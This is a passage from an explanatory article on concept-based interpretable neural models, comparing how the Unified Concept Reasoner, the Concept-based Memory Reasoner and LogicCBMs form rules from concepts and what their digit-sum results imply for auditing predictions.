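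Debot and colleagues prove that two rules per concept are enough for the model to imitate any yes-or-no classifier. If the rules for a concept are "A" and "NOT A", exactly one of them holds for any input, so a selector that can detect whether A is true can produce either answer by choosing between them. The model uses the same reconstruction term as its predecessor to discourage such rules. The source concepts remain as opaque as in any other concept bottleneck model.

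### Local and global rules in one model

In the Unified Concept Reasoner, from the workshop paper by Debot and Marra, one part of the model writes a new rule for each input, as the Deep Concept Reasoner does. Another part picks the most similar rule from a rulebook by comparing the lists of numbers that represent the rules inside the model. Training makes the two rules more similar, and the user can take the prediction from either.

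Debot and Marra tested it only on digit sums. With up to 20 rules for each sum, the written rule matched the one from the rulebook in 98.86% of cases where the sum in question was correct and 74.21% of cases where it wasn't. The lower figure is not surprising, since any rule that fails gives the correct answer, "no", when the sum is wrong.

Comparing the two parts shows whether the rulebook is large enough. With two rules per sum, the written rules classified 99.9% of the training examples correctly and the rulebook only 13.3%. Two rules can't cover a sum like 9, which ten pairs of digits produce. With 20 rules per sum, the rulebook reached 98.0%. A designer can therefore choose the size of the rulebook without knowing the correct rules in advance. But if users take their predictions from the written rules, the rulebook no longer guarantees anything about those predictions. It covers 98.86%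 of the cases where the answer is "yes", and an auditor may be most interested in the remaining 1.14%.

*LogicCBMs* (2025) instead puts learned logic gates between the concepts and the classes. The gates let a concept-based model combine concepts in ways that a weighted sum can't, such as "exactly one of these two". If the gates are the same for every input, no selector can bring in outside information, and a user can read the complete path from concepts to class. Missing concepts should then lower the model's accuracy, whereas the Concept-based Memory Reasoner would make up for them with outside information.
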